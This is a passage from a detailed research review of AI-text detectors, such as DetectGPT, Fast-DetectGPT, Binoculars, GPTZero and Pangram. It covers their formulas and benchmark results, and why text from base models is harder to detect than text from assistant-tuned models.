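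The training data may matter more than the stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares three versions of OLMo 3's post-training. When the supervised answers came from only two teacher models, most of the diversity disappeared during supervised fine-tuning. With a broader mix of sources, the largest drop came during DPO. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits Tülu 3 had learned from its supervised data and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

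Results for supervised fine-tuning are harder to interpret when the example answers come from a teacher model that has already gone through preference training. A student model that imitates those answers can pick up the tastes of the teacher's raters. The style would then appear during the student's supervised fine-tuning, even though it originated in the teacher's preference training.

To isolate the effect of one ingredient, researchers would need to train several copies of the same base model and change one thing at a time. Some copies would learn from answers written by people and others from an assistant's answers to the same prompts. Within each group, some copies would skip preference training, some would use the original pairs of answers, and some would use pairs edited to remove a particular habit. Peng and colleagues propose a smaller version that keeps the supervised model fixed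 and edits only the preference pairs that contain "not X, but Y". All copies would need the same prompts and number of training steps, and researchers would need to repeat each run with different random seeds to see how much the style varies by chance.

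## How do likelihood detectors score base-model and assistant-tuned text?

Likelihood detectors score a text with the probabilities of an existing language model. They need no labelled examples, so in principle they could recognise machine text in any style, but the best-known ones measure whether a text is more predictable than expected under a language model. This is usually true of assistant-tuned text, but often not of text sampled from a base model unless the decoding rule favoured likely tokens.

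### From perplexity to DetectGPT

The simplest likelihood detector flags a text if its log-perplexity, or average surprisal, is below a threshold. For *L* tokens with probabilities *p*(*x*ᵢ), the formula is

log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ)

Surprisal depends on subject and genre as well as on the author, which weakens this rule. A recipe written by a person may well be more predictable than a poem written by a language model.

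Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed comparing each text with slightly reworded versions of itself. Their hypothesis was that a model's own text lies near a local peak of the model's probability, so most small changes make it less probable. Changes to a human text could make it more or less probable. The score is

*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x̃*)

where *x* is the text and each *x̃* is a reworded version. An unusual subject lowers both terms, so it largely cancels out.

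Mitchell and colleagues made each rewording by hiding random two-word spans until 15% of the words were missing, then having T5, a model that fills gaps in text, replace them. They made 100 rewordings of each text and divided the score by the standard deviation of the rewordings' log-probabilities.

The DetectGPT paper tested detectors on five base models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with each model scoring its own output. It reported results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a more machine-like score than a random human text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On continuations of news articles, the average AUROC was 0.83 for plain log-probability and 0.97 for DetectGPT. On Wikipedia passages, the figures were 0.82 and 0.92.

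DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model has to process every reworded version of the text from scratch. Changing one word alters the probabilities of all the words after it.

### Comparing each token with its alternatives

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the need for rewordings. When a language model scores a text, it already calculates a probability for every possible token at every position. Fast-DetectGPT uses these probabilities to draw alternatives for each token while leaving the preceding text unchanged. Its score is

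*d*(*x*) = (log *p*(*x*) − *μ*)/*σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when every token is redrawn in this way. If the same model draws the alternatives and scores them, −*μ* is the sum of the entropies at each position. The numerator is then the surprisal that the model expected minus the surprisal that it measured, so a positive score means the text was more predictable than expected.

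In a speed test, Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds to do work that took DetectGPT 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours. It was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.989 compared with DetectGPT's 0.955 when each of the same five base models scored text it had generated. Neither part of the numerator did as well alone. Surprisal had an AUROC of 0.868, and entropy had 0.505, which is hardly better than guessing.

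Bao and colleagues also tested text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They could not use those models' probabilities, so they used probabilities from the older base models GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

| Method | Five base models, scored by themselves | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain surprisal | 0.868 | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.822 | 0.623 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.962 | 0.906 |

Plain surprisal was better at telling ChatGPT text from human text than at telling base-model text from human text, even though the base models were scoring their own output, which makes detection easier. The averages cover partly different collections, but the gap also appeared on news articles alone, where surprisal had an AUROC of 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.83 for the base models. This is early evidence that assistant-tuned text is unusually predictable even to an unrelated model. GPT-4's lower figure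 shows that the effect varies between assistants.

### Binoculars and the capybara problem

A detector usually receives a model's answer without the prompt that led to it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's answer introduces a "Dr. Capy Cosmos" who studies black holes. The answer is unsurprising given the prompt, but without it the combination of words is very unlikely. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a simple perplexity detector would attribute it to a person, and DetectGPT also misclassified it.

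Their detector, Binoculars, divides the surprisal of a text by the surprisal that a language model's own choices would have had in the same context:

*B* = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

A strange subject raises both the numerator and the denominator of the Binoculars score. The capybara text scored 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901, so it classified this one correctly. Hans and colleagues chose that threshold because it gave the highest accuracy on their reference texts. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 0.01% of human texts, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts.

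The default version uses two models, Falcon-7B, which is a base model, and its tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. It is easy to mix up their roles, because the paper is not consistent about which model it calls the "observer" and which the "performer". According to the stated settings, the tuned model measures surprisal in both parts of the fraction, and the base model supplies the choices whose surprisal goes into the denominator. If *p* is the base model's probability and *q* the tuned model's, the two parts are

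numerator = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ log *q*(*x*ᵢ)

denominator = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*ᵢ(*v*) log *q*ᵢ(*v*)

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. A low score therefore means that the text was more predictable to an assistant-tuned model than a base model's choices would have been. This makes Binoculars partly a test for the assistant manner, although Hans and colleagues present it as a general detector of machine text.

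One of their experiments supports this reading. They started with Falcon-7B in both roles, then tuned one copy on instructions and measured detection after 1, 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps. Detection improved almost steadily with tuning and was best with the fully tuned Falcon-7B-Instruct. Using the base model in both roles was still competitive on ChatGPT's text, so a tuned model improves the detector but isn't essential.

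### A worked example

Suppose only four tokens can come next. The table shows the probability that the scoring base model assigns to each token, and how often a tuned model and a human author choose it. Surprisal is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Token | Base model | Tuned model | Human | Surprisal under the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
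| A | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.30 |

The average surprisal, weighted by each writer's rates, is 1.28 nats for the base model's own samples, 0.99 for the tuned model's text and 1.47 for the human's. Dividing each average by the base model's expected surprisal, which is its entropy at this point (1.28 nats), gives ratios of 1.00 for base samples, 0.77 for tuned text and 1.15 for human text.

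The ratio of 1.00 doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If a program samples from *p* without altering it, each token *v* appears with probability *p*(*v*) and has a surprisal of −log *p*(*v*). The average surprisal is therefore −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), which is also the expected surprisal. This is true at every position, so in a long text the total actual and expected surprisals are almost equal and their ratio approaches 1. In Fast-DetectGPT, the equivalent result is an average score of 0. Neither measure therefore marks an unaltered sample from the scoring model as too predictable.

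Base-model text could be distinguishable from human text if people choose unlikely words more often than the model predicts, but pretraining makes this less likely because it rewards the model for matching the frequencies of words in human writing. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that tokens with a predicted probability of 10% appear 10% of the time, human text will also have the expected surprisal on average. Real human texts seem close to this. Hans and colleagues report an average Binoculars score of about 1 for human text, and in experiments by Bao and colleagues, human text scored close to 0.

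Using two models, as Binoculars does, doesn't change the result for base samples. If the tuned model in the table measures surprisal, the base model's choices average 1.86 nats, the tuned model's 0.54 and the human's 2.42. Dividing by 1.86 gives ratios of 1.00, 0.29 and 1.30. Tuned and human text are now much further apart, but base samples still have a ratio of 1 because the denominator is the average surprisal of the base model's own choices. A real tuned model would be less extreme than this one, so the scores would be closer together.

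The argument applies only when the expected choices come from the same model that generated the text. Text from a different base model could score higher or lower, so only experiments can show how easy it is to detect.

### Base and chat models in RAID

The largest early comparison is *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with about 509,000 machine texts, not counting versions altered to evade detection. Eleven models wrote texts in eight genres, including news, recipes, poems and Reddit posts, based on the titles of human texts. Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors and set each one's threshold to flag 5% of human texts. The table gives the share of machine texts that four of the detectors caught.

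| Detector | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, chat | MPT-30B, base | MPT-30B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 62.3% | 91.7% | 45.2% | 70.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 58.2% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% |
| GPTZero | 28.9% | 95.6% | 24.8% | 85.9% |
| Originality | 71.0% | 95.5% | 58.1% | 76.2% |

All 12 detectors caught more text from Mistral's chat version than from its base version, and nine did the same for MPT. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained on the output of GPT-2, a base model. That training may have helped them detect text from MPT's base version. The third exception was Originality, a commercial detector. GPTZero, also commercial, had the largest gap between Mistral's two versions, at almost 67 percentage points.

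Dugan and colleagues also measured the average perplexity of the texts with two scoring models, Llama 7B and GPT-2 XL.

| Writer | Perplexity under Llama 7B | Perplexity under GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 9.09 | 21.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.33 | 8.10 |
| Mistral, base | 7.74 | 17.9 |
| Mistral, chat | 4.31 | 10.3 |
| MPT, base | 14.0 | 66.9 |
| MPT, chat | 7.06 | 56.3 |

Under Llama 7B, the perplexities for human text, base Mistral and chat Mistral correspond to 2.21, 2.05 and 1.46 nats per token. Base Mistral's text was only 0.16 nats per token more predictable than human text, while chat Mistral's was 0.75 more predictable. The 0.75-nat difference is larger than the one Sui found when an independent model scored tuned models' fiction. But Sui sampled at temperature 1, whereas RAID's averages include text generated by always choosing the most likely token.

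The other rows show how unreliable plain perplexity can be. GPT-2 XL's text had unusually low perplexity under GPT-2 XL but was close to human text under Llama. Text from both versions of MPT had much higher perplexity than human text under GPT-2 XL, so a detector that flagged low perplexity would have rated it as more human than the human texts. Some of this difference may be due to a few extreme outputs, which can raise average perplexity considerably.

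Of the models that RAID lists as "non-chat", only GPT-2 XL, Mistral 7B and MPT-30B are base models. "GPT-3" is text-davinci-002 in the list of models and text-davinci-003 in the description, and OpenAI had tuned both to follow instructions. The chat and non-chat versions of Cohere are the same tuned model, *command*, accessed through two interfaces. Binoculars caught 99.2% of the GPT-3 texts and 94.8% of the non-chat Cohere texts, as large a share as it caught from most chat models. The gap in its results is therefore between tuned and base models, rather than between models labeled "chat" and "non-chat".

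The Cohere results also provide a rough check on the effect of prompts. Dugan and colleagues gave chat models instructions such as "Write a recipe", and gave non-chat models an introduction to a web page, such as "The following is the full text of a recipe". Changing the interface and prompt for Cohere's single model barely affected Binoculars, which caught 94.8% of the text in one setup and 95.4% in the other, but it raised GPTZero's rate from 43.9% to 74.6%. The prompts may therefore explain part of GPTZero's gap for Mistral and MPT, although 31 points would account for less than half of the gap for Mistral.

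### The effect of decoding

RAID's overall rates combine several decoding rules, which affect base and assistant-tuned models differently. In the four-token example, changing only the decoding rule makes the base model's text more predictable than the average implied by that model's own probabilities.

| Decoding rule | Average surprisal (nats) | Ratio to expected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
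| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| Sampling from the two likeliest tokens | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| Always the likeliest token (greedy) | 0.92 | 0.72 |

With greedy decoding, the base model's ratio is lower than the tuned model's 0.77, so you can't tell from a low ratio whether tuning or decoding made the text predictable.

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues studied decoding before chatbots were common. They generated text from GPT-2 with three decoding methods and trained a separate classifier to recognise each kind. University students also judged the texts after working through ten examples.

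| Decoding of GPT-2 | Trained classifier | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, from the 40 likeliest tokens | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p, with a cut-off of 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Untruncated sampling | 79% | 71% |

The figures are accuracies on 192-token excerpts, where guessing would give 50%. Top-k text was the easiest for the classifier to detect and the hardest for the students. Removing unlikely tokens prevents the odd word choices that people notice, but leaves too many common words. Up to 80% of the top-k text consisted of 500 different tokens, while human text and the other two kinds needed at least 1,100 to reach that share.

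RAID adds a repetition penalty, a setting that earlier detection studies had mostly ignored. Before choosing each token, the program divides the raw score of every token that has already appeared by 1.2. A score of 12 becomes 10, for example, which makes that token about seven times less likely relative to one that hasn't appeared. The penalty prevents loops, but it also applies to ordinary words like "the", so the program sometimes has to choose words that have a low probability under the model.

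The next table gives detection rates for the three true base models together (GPT-2, Mistral and MPT) and for three chat models (Mistral, MPT and Llama 2), again with 5% of human texts flagged.

| Decoding | Binoculars, base | Binoculars, chat | GPTZero, base | GPTZero, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Greedy with penalty | 62.3% | 86.6% | 34.6% | 93.7% |
| Sampling | 72.4% | 99.7% | 9.4% | 98.4% |
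| Sampling with penalty | 0.6% | 60.6% | 4.8% | 82.5% |

Without the penalty, Binoculars caught nearly all chat text, whether the program sampled tokens or always chose the most likely one (greedy decoding). It caught base text equally well with greedy decoding but missed more than a quarter of it with sampling. This fits the evidence that tuning usually narrows a model's choices, which keeps its text predictable even with sampling. Base text is as predictable only when the decoding rule restricts the choice of tokens.

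Likelihood detectors can detect base-model text. Binoculars catches 72.4% of sampled base text, which the four-token argument alone wouldn't predict. One possible reason is that none of these texts came from Falcon, so their expected ratio need not be 1. Text from GPT-2 and the other base models was also more repetitive than human text, which makes it more predictable, although sampling reduced the repetition.

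With both sampling and the penalty, Binoculars flagged only 0.6% of base-model texts, compared with 5% of human texts. By its measure, the base-model texts were less machine-like than human writing. Hans and colleagues saw a more extreme form of this effect when they scored random sequences of tokens. The average score was about 1.35, so Binoculars confidently classified the sequences as human.

The penalty also complicates RAID's main comparison between base and chat models. Half of the outputs from Mistral and MPT, both base and chat, used it, and it lowered Binoculars' detection rate much more for the base models. Sampling without a penalty is the fairest test of tuning's effect, and under that condition the gap between base and chat models was about 27 points for Binoculars and 89 for GPTZero. The two groups aren't perfectly matched, since only the base group includes GPT-2 and only the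 chat group includes Llama 2.

### Why early studies found base models easy to detect

DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT had average AUROCs above 0.95 on base models, which seems to contradict RAID. One reason for the difference is that the model that wrote each text also scored it. When GPT-Neo scored text from the four other base models, DetectGPT's average AUROC on that text fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Fast-DetectGPT depended less on knowing the source model. When GPT-Neo scored GPT-NeoX's text and GPT-J generated the alternative wordings it compares, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell only from 0.975 to 0.940.

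Decoding is another likely reason, but the evidence is less direct. Bao and colleagues report that machine text typically scored around 3, although an unaltered sample from the scoring model should average 0. If each model scored its own text in that comparison, something must have shifted its choices towards likely tokens, as top-k or top-p sampling would. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues used top-k, top-p and a temperature of 0.8, and Fast-DetectGPT's lead over DetectGPT was large with all three.

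Mitchell and colleagues say they sampled from the unaltered probabilities, so truncation can't explain their results unless the software applied it without their knowledge. But the argument that base samples have a ratio of 1 doesn't apply to DetectGPT, because T5 generates the replacement words, and these can be less probable under the source model than the words that model generated. DetectGPT can therefore give a positive score even to samples from the unaltered probabilities.

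Hans and colleagues also report success in detecting text from Falcon-7B, the model that supplies the expected choices in Binoculars. Falcon continued the first 50 tokens of news stories and biomedical texts. Text sampled from its unaltered probabilities should have scored about 1, close to the human average. Their description of these texts doesn't give a decoding rule, so greedy or truncated decoding may explain the result, as may repetition.

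A detector's accuracy also depends on which human texts it is tested on. Ippolito and colleagues used GPT-2's probabilities to detect GPT-2, yet a simple rule based on the total probability of a text was right only 61 to 65% of the time. They drew their human texts from the same collection of web pages that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, so the human and machine texts differed little in genre. An earlier detector, GLTR, had an AUROC of 0.87 in its original test but only 0.52 to 0.56 in theirs. Ippolito and colleagues attribute the drop to the original test's human texts, which came from children's books, scientific abstracts and newspapers. If the human and machine texts differ in genre, a detector can succeed by recognising the genre.

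A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector, because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including ones that flag many human texts. In one test by Hans and colleagues, a version of Binoculars built on Llama models had an AUROC of 0.997 but caught only 0.3% of machine texts when they allowed it to flag 0.01% of human texts. RAID's results are more informative than AUROC because they fix the share of human texts flagged at 5%.

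### Results since RAID

Later work confirms that both the generating model's training and the prompt affect detection. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) tested detectors on texts from models that were first given human-written examples, a technique that RAID excluded. They also continued the pretraining of 18 small language models on texts from particular genres, using only next-token prediction and no instruction or preference data.

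Many existing detectors did much worse on these texts than in earlier benchmarks. Continued pretraining made the small models' output harder to detect, even for classifiers that Thorat and Caines had trained on their own dataset. Assistant tuning usually has the opposite effect, and the result fits the idea that learning to predict human text makes a model's output more like human text. But the comparison is between two versions of a text predictor rather than between a base model and its chat version, so it supports RAID's finding only indirectly.

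Anand and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct confirmation. In their matched continuations, Pangram and GPTZero flagged most of the tuned text and very little of the base text.

Detectors can also miss assistant-tuned text. When Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on new answers from two commercial models in March 2024, it missed 4 of 129 answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro and 75 of 129 by GPT-4. Binoculars had caught about 90% of the GPT-4 answers in an existing collection, so results can differ greatly even between samples from models with the same name.

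Other results show that detectors can catch base-model text with suitable training. According to Thorat and Caines, the best entry in a 2025 competition that used RAID was a small trained classifier that caught 97.7% of machine texts while flagging 5% of human ones. The three true base models wrote about 35% of RAID's unaltered machine texts. If the competition used a similar mix, the classifier must have caught at least 93% of the base-model text, even if all of its misses came from those models. The low detection rates in RAID therefore reflect what early-2024 detectors measured or were trained on, and don't prove that base-model text is undetectable.

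## Do trained detectors recognise machines or assistants?

A trained detector may use any difference between the human and machine texts it learns from. If all the machine examples come from assistants, assistant style predicts the label as well as any deeper trace of machine authorship would. Only tests on base-model text can show which one the detector relies on.

### Accuracy on assistant text

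The best commercial detectors make very few mistakes on the kind of text their customers usually worry about. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novel excerpts, news articles, résumés, blog posts and reviews. Four assistant models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a passage of similar content and length to match every human one. The table shows the range of each detector's error rates across genres and, for AI texts it missed, across models as well.

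| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Originality | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7.0% |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave the best results on these same passages, so the table shows every detector at its best. Pangram's threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. But its error rates on medium and long passages stayed close to zero at other thresholds too, so choosing thresholds this way doesn't explain its success.

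We can't tell from these results whether the commercial detectors recognise machines or assistants, because the main test included no base model. The RoBERTa classifier's failure is more informative, since its machine training examples came from GPT-2, a base model. On GPT-4.1's product reviews, it caught 49% of the machine texts and flagged about 31% of the human ones, which isn't much better than guessing. Tuning may not be the only reason, since GPT-2 is also far older and smaller than these assistants, but the failure shows that a detector trained on one kind of machine text can be almost useless on another.

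### Base and tuned continuations

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested GPTZero and Pangram on text from base and tuned models. They took the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages from two detection benchmarks. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B then wrote one continuation per sentence, and the detectors scored only the new text. Both detectors return a probability that a person wrote the text. For the base Llama, the average was 96.7% from GPTZero and 98.8% from Pangram. For the tuned Llama, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps for Qwen were similar.

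A detector of machine authorship should have given all of these texts a low probability of being human-written. Xu and colleagues also trained the tuned models further on educational web pages, using ordinary next-token prediction, and the detectors then rated their continuations as much more human. Machines wrote the text both before and after this training, so the scores must have changed because the way the machines wrote changed. They conclude that current detectors respond mainly to the effects of post-training and to the context in which a model writes, rather than to AI text in general.

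Two models can take a one-sentence opening in very different directions. Anand and colleagues' matched continuations allow a more tightly controlled comparison. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base text and 98.5% of the tuned text, while GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%.

Pangram distinguished tuned text from human text with 98.2% accuracy, and GPTZero with 90.9%. If the human and tuned sets were the same size, both detectors flagged roughly 2 to 3% of human texts. On that estimate, GPTZero flagged base-model text about as often as human writing, and Pangram flagged it about four times as often. Both detectors were only 60% accurate on scientific abstracts, but that figure deserves little weight because the published averages are consistent only if it comes from a single model.

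Prompts explain some of the gap in detection rates between base and tuned text. When Anand and colleagues gave tuned models the same plain prompts as their base versions, detection rates were still higher for the tuned versions, by 30.8 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 50.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Pangram's average gap in the main test was 89 points. If the figures for the three models also come from Pangram, the usual chat prompt may account for more than half of Qwen's gap and none of Gemma's. The plain prompts also made the tuned models write noticeably worse, which could have changed the detection rates.

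*SPADE* (2026) presents a detector that uses a learned prompt to steer a language model, and reports a similar weakness on the RAID benchmark. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 for Mistral's chat version and 0.77 for its base version, and 0.97 and 0.79 for MPT's. It also fell from 0.88 to 0.77 between two sets of Cohere texts that the paper labels "instruct" and "base". But both sets came from the same tuned model with different prompts, so tuning can't have caused that drop. The prompts probably contributed to the drops for Mistral and MPT as well.

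*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that the newer Pangram 4 still flags base-model continuations far less often than assistant output.

### The quality of base-model text

Base-model text escapes detection despite being rated less fluent and less relevant than tuned text. Anand and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare base and tuned continuations of the same 50 openings. The tuned text won 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance, counting ties as half a win. On a five-point scale, it scored an average of 1.69 points higher for fluency and 2.82 points higher for relevance. One of the paper's authors also rated 20 pairs and gave the tuned text smaller leads of 0.86 points for fluency and 1.00 for relevance.

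Claude is itself an assistant and may favour writing like its own. The relevance scores also put the base models at a disadvantage, because they measure how well a text follows instructions that only the tuned models received. Even allowing for this, much of the text that the detectors passed as human would have seemed weak to a reader. The detectors aren't responding to a lack of fluency or a tendency to wander off the subject.

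### Overlap with older human writing

In the same study, Anand and colleagues also measured human likeness without a detector. They built a searchable collection of about 600 billion tokens, mostly human writing from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears verbatim in the collection, then averaged these lengths over the text. For example, if the first four words of a five-word text appear together in the collection but the last word matches only by itself, the run lengths are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which average 2.2.

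| Kind of text | Human | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| Short fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |

In all five rows, base-model text shared longer runs of words with the collection than tuned text did. The order was the same when the researchers counted only long matches. In news, matching runs of at least ten words covered 55% of the human text, 25% of the base text and 12% of the tuned text.

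The human figures are partly an artefact because the collection includes the sources of some of the human texts, such as the essay website and Reddit, so a human continuation may match itself. The opinion pieces had the least direct coverage, and their human lead over base text shrinks to one word. A base model can also raise its score by reproducing passages memorised in pretraining, which is not the same as writing in a human style.

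By this measure, base-model text is closer to tuned text than to human writing in every row. This is true even of opinion pieces, where self-matching should matter least. There, the base figure is 1.00 below the human figure but only 0.33 above the tuned one. GPTZero and Pangram place base-model text much closer to human writing than this measure does.

### Fast-DetectGPT, the exception

Of the seven detectors in the study, only Fast-DetectGPT did not flag tuned text more often than base text. Anand and colleagues attribute this to unreliability, because it flagged more of the human texts. But it was 87.5% accurate at telling tuned text from human text, compared with 81.5% for Binoculars, which did flag tuned text more often than base text. In RAID, however, Fast-DetectGPT caught more text from the chat versions of Mistral and MPT than from their base versions.

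The difference most likely comes from the thresholds. Dugan and colleagues set each detector in RAID to flag 5% of human texts, while Anand and colleagues used fixed thresholds. In a smaller test on three of their tuned models, Fast-DetectGPT detected 95 to 98% of the generated texts. Combined with an overall accuracy of 87.5%, this implies that it flagged about a fifth of human texts, again assuming sets of equal size. A detector that flags this much human text will also flag a lot of base-model text, which leaves little room for tuned text to be flagged more often.

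Decoding may also have contributed. The top-p cut-off of 0.95 would have made base-model text easier for a likelihood detector to catch. But Binoculars still showed a gap when it scored the same texts with the same two Falcon models. Its threshold here was 0.85, stricter than the 0.901 that Hans and colleagues chose, so the two results fit the threshold explanation better than the decoding one.

### Detectability after supervised tuning and RLHF

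Testing a model after each stage of training can show when its text becomes detectable, which comparing only the base model and the finished assistant can't. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, tested Llama 7B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. The two tasks were following general instructions and answering questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each test used 100 machine texts and 100 human ones. The table gives the AUROC.

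| Task | Detector | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Stack Exchange | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Stack Exchange | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each added about 0.11 to both detectors' scores on general instructions. Length explains part of this rise, because both detectors, especially GPTZero, generally did better on longer texts. When asked what soil suits a cactus, for example, the base model answered in six words, while the RLHF model wrote a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. The human texts were also a poor match, since they were experts' answers to biomedical questions. But all three versions of the model were compared with those same texts, so the mismatch can't easily explain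 the rise from one version to the next.

The pattern disappears on Stack Exchange, where Fast-DetectGPT did worse after each stage and GPTZero improved and then declined. Xu and Zubiaga point to the code in these answers, which may confuse a trained detector. The training data also differed. The instruction model learned from answers by text-davinci-003, itself a tuned model, and from preference judgments by other language models, while the Stack Exchange model learned from people's answers and votes. Its text may have stayed harder to detect because the model had no assistant to imitate. If so, the source of the training data matters more than whether a model goes through RLHF.

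Supporting that reading would take a larger experiment. With 100 texts of each kind, the fall from 0.91 to 0.84 is about as large as chance could produce, but the rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is much larger.

*ReMoDetect* (2024) uses the effects of preference training to detect AI text. It scores each text with a reward model, assuming that text from tuned models will score higher than most human writing. Its developers started with an open reward model with 500 million parameters and trained it further, partly on human text rephrased by a tuned Llama 3 70B. They aimed specifically to detect text from "aligned" models, and tested the detector on news, essays, fiction and biomedical writing.

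A high reward is a sign that raters would like a text, whoever wrote it. If reward models give base-model continuations low scores, as Claude does, this kind of detector should miss most of them. It might also flag people who write in the polished, helpful style raters prefer.

### Training data or closeness to human text

Trained detectors miss base-model text, perhaps because their training sets contained hardly any of it, or because it is so close to human writing that it is hard for any detector to identify.

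Other failures of trained detectors support the explanation based on training data. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) argues that detectors learn the features of the AI texts in their training data rather than those of AI-generated language in general. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that scored almost perfectly on familiar material but did much worse when the topic or the generating model changed, confidently labelling most human texts as machine-written. A classifier that had found a general mark of machine authorship would not fail this way.

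Likelihood detectors, which aren't trained on labelled examples, also caught less base-model text than assistant-tuned text in RAID, so training data can't be the whole explanation. The result suggests that base-model text is closer to human text in predictability. The gap was much larger for GPTZero than for Binoculars, and GPTZero's training data may account for some of the difference.

There is a mathematical limit on what retraining could achieve. A detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its detection rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any set of texts:

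detection rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.3, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 31% of machine texts, however good its training data. Pretraining tends to reduce this distance, and post-training can increase it again.

Detection also depends on the length of the text. Suppose 20% of a person's words are rare, compared with 18% of a model's. In 100 words, the expected difference is 2 words, and the standard deviation due to chance is about 4. In 10,000 words, the expected difference is 200 and the standard deviation is about 40. A model could therefore be very hard to detect in a short review but easy to detect in a book.

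Existing base models seem to be far from this limit. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* trained a single detector, based on patterns in surprisal, on human text and text from eight versions of OLMo 3 7B, including the base model. On held-out texts, it was 97.33% accurate for the base model and made no mistakes for the versions trained with DPO or trained to reason step by step. If the test set had equal numbers of human and machine texts, the base model's detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by about 0.95, so the distance must have been at least that large in this sample.

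Base-model text was still the hardest of the eight kinds to detect, as expected if it is closer to human writing. The margin is small, since four mistakes in 150 texts would give a score of 97.33%. More importantly, the training and test texts came from the same models and the same collection. The detector may have learned the quirks of that collection, and any difference in subject or formatting between its human and machine texts would also have inflated the distance. The same caution applies to the trained classifier that won the 2025 competition on RAID.

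### What retraining would show

A fairer experiment would train three copies of one classifier on the same human texts, but with machine texts from assistants for the first, from base models for the second, and from both for the third. Researchers would then test each copy on models and topics absent from its training data, with its threshold set to flag 1% of new human texts.

If the copy trained on base-model text caught most text from unfamiliar base models, that would mean today's detectors miss such text mainly because of their training data. If it caught text only from the base models in its training data, it would have learned those models' individual quirks. If it could catch base-model text only by wrongly flagging many more human writers, that would be good evidence that base-model text is intrinsically close to human writing, at least at the lengths tested.

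The same copy should also be tested on text from assistants, which it would never have seen in training. If it could detect that text, this would suggest that all machine text shares some mark regardless of style. The RoBERTa classifier's poor results give some reason to doubt that it would succeed, but that classifier was trained on text from a single 2019 model, and one trained on many recent base models might do better.

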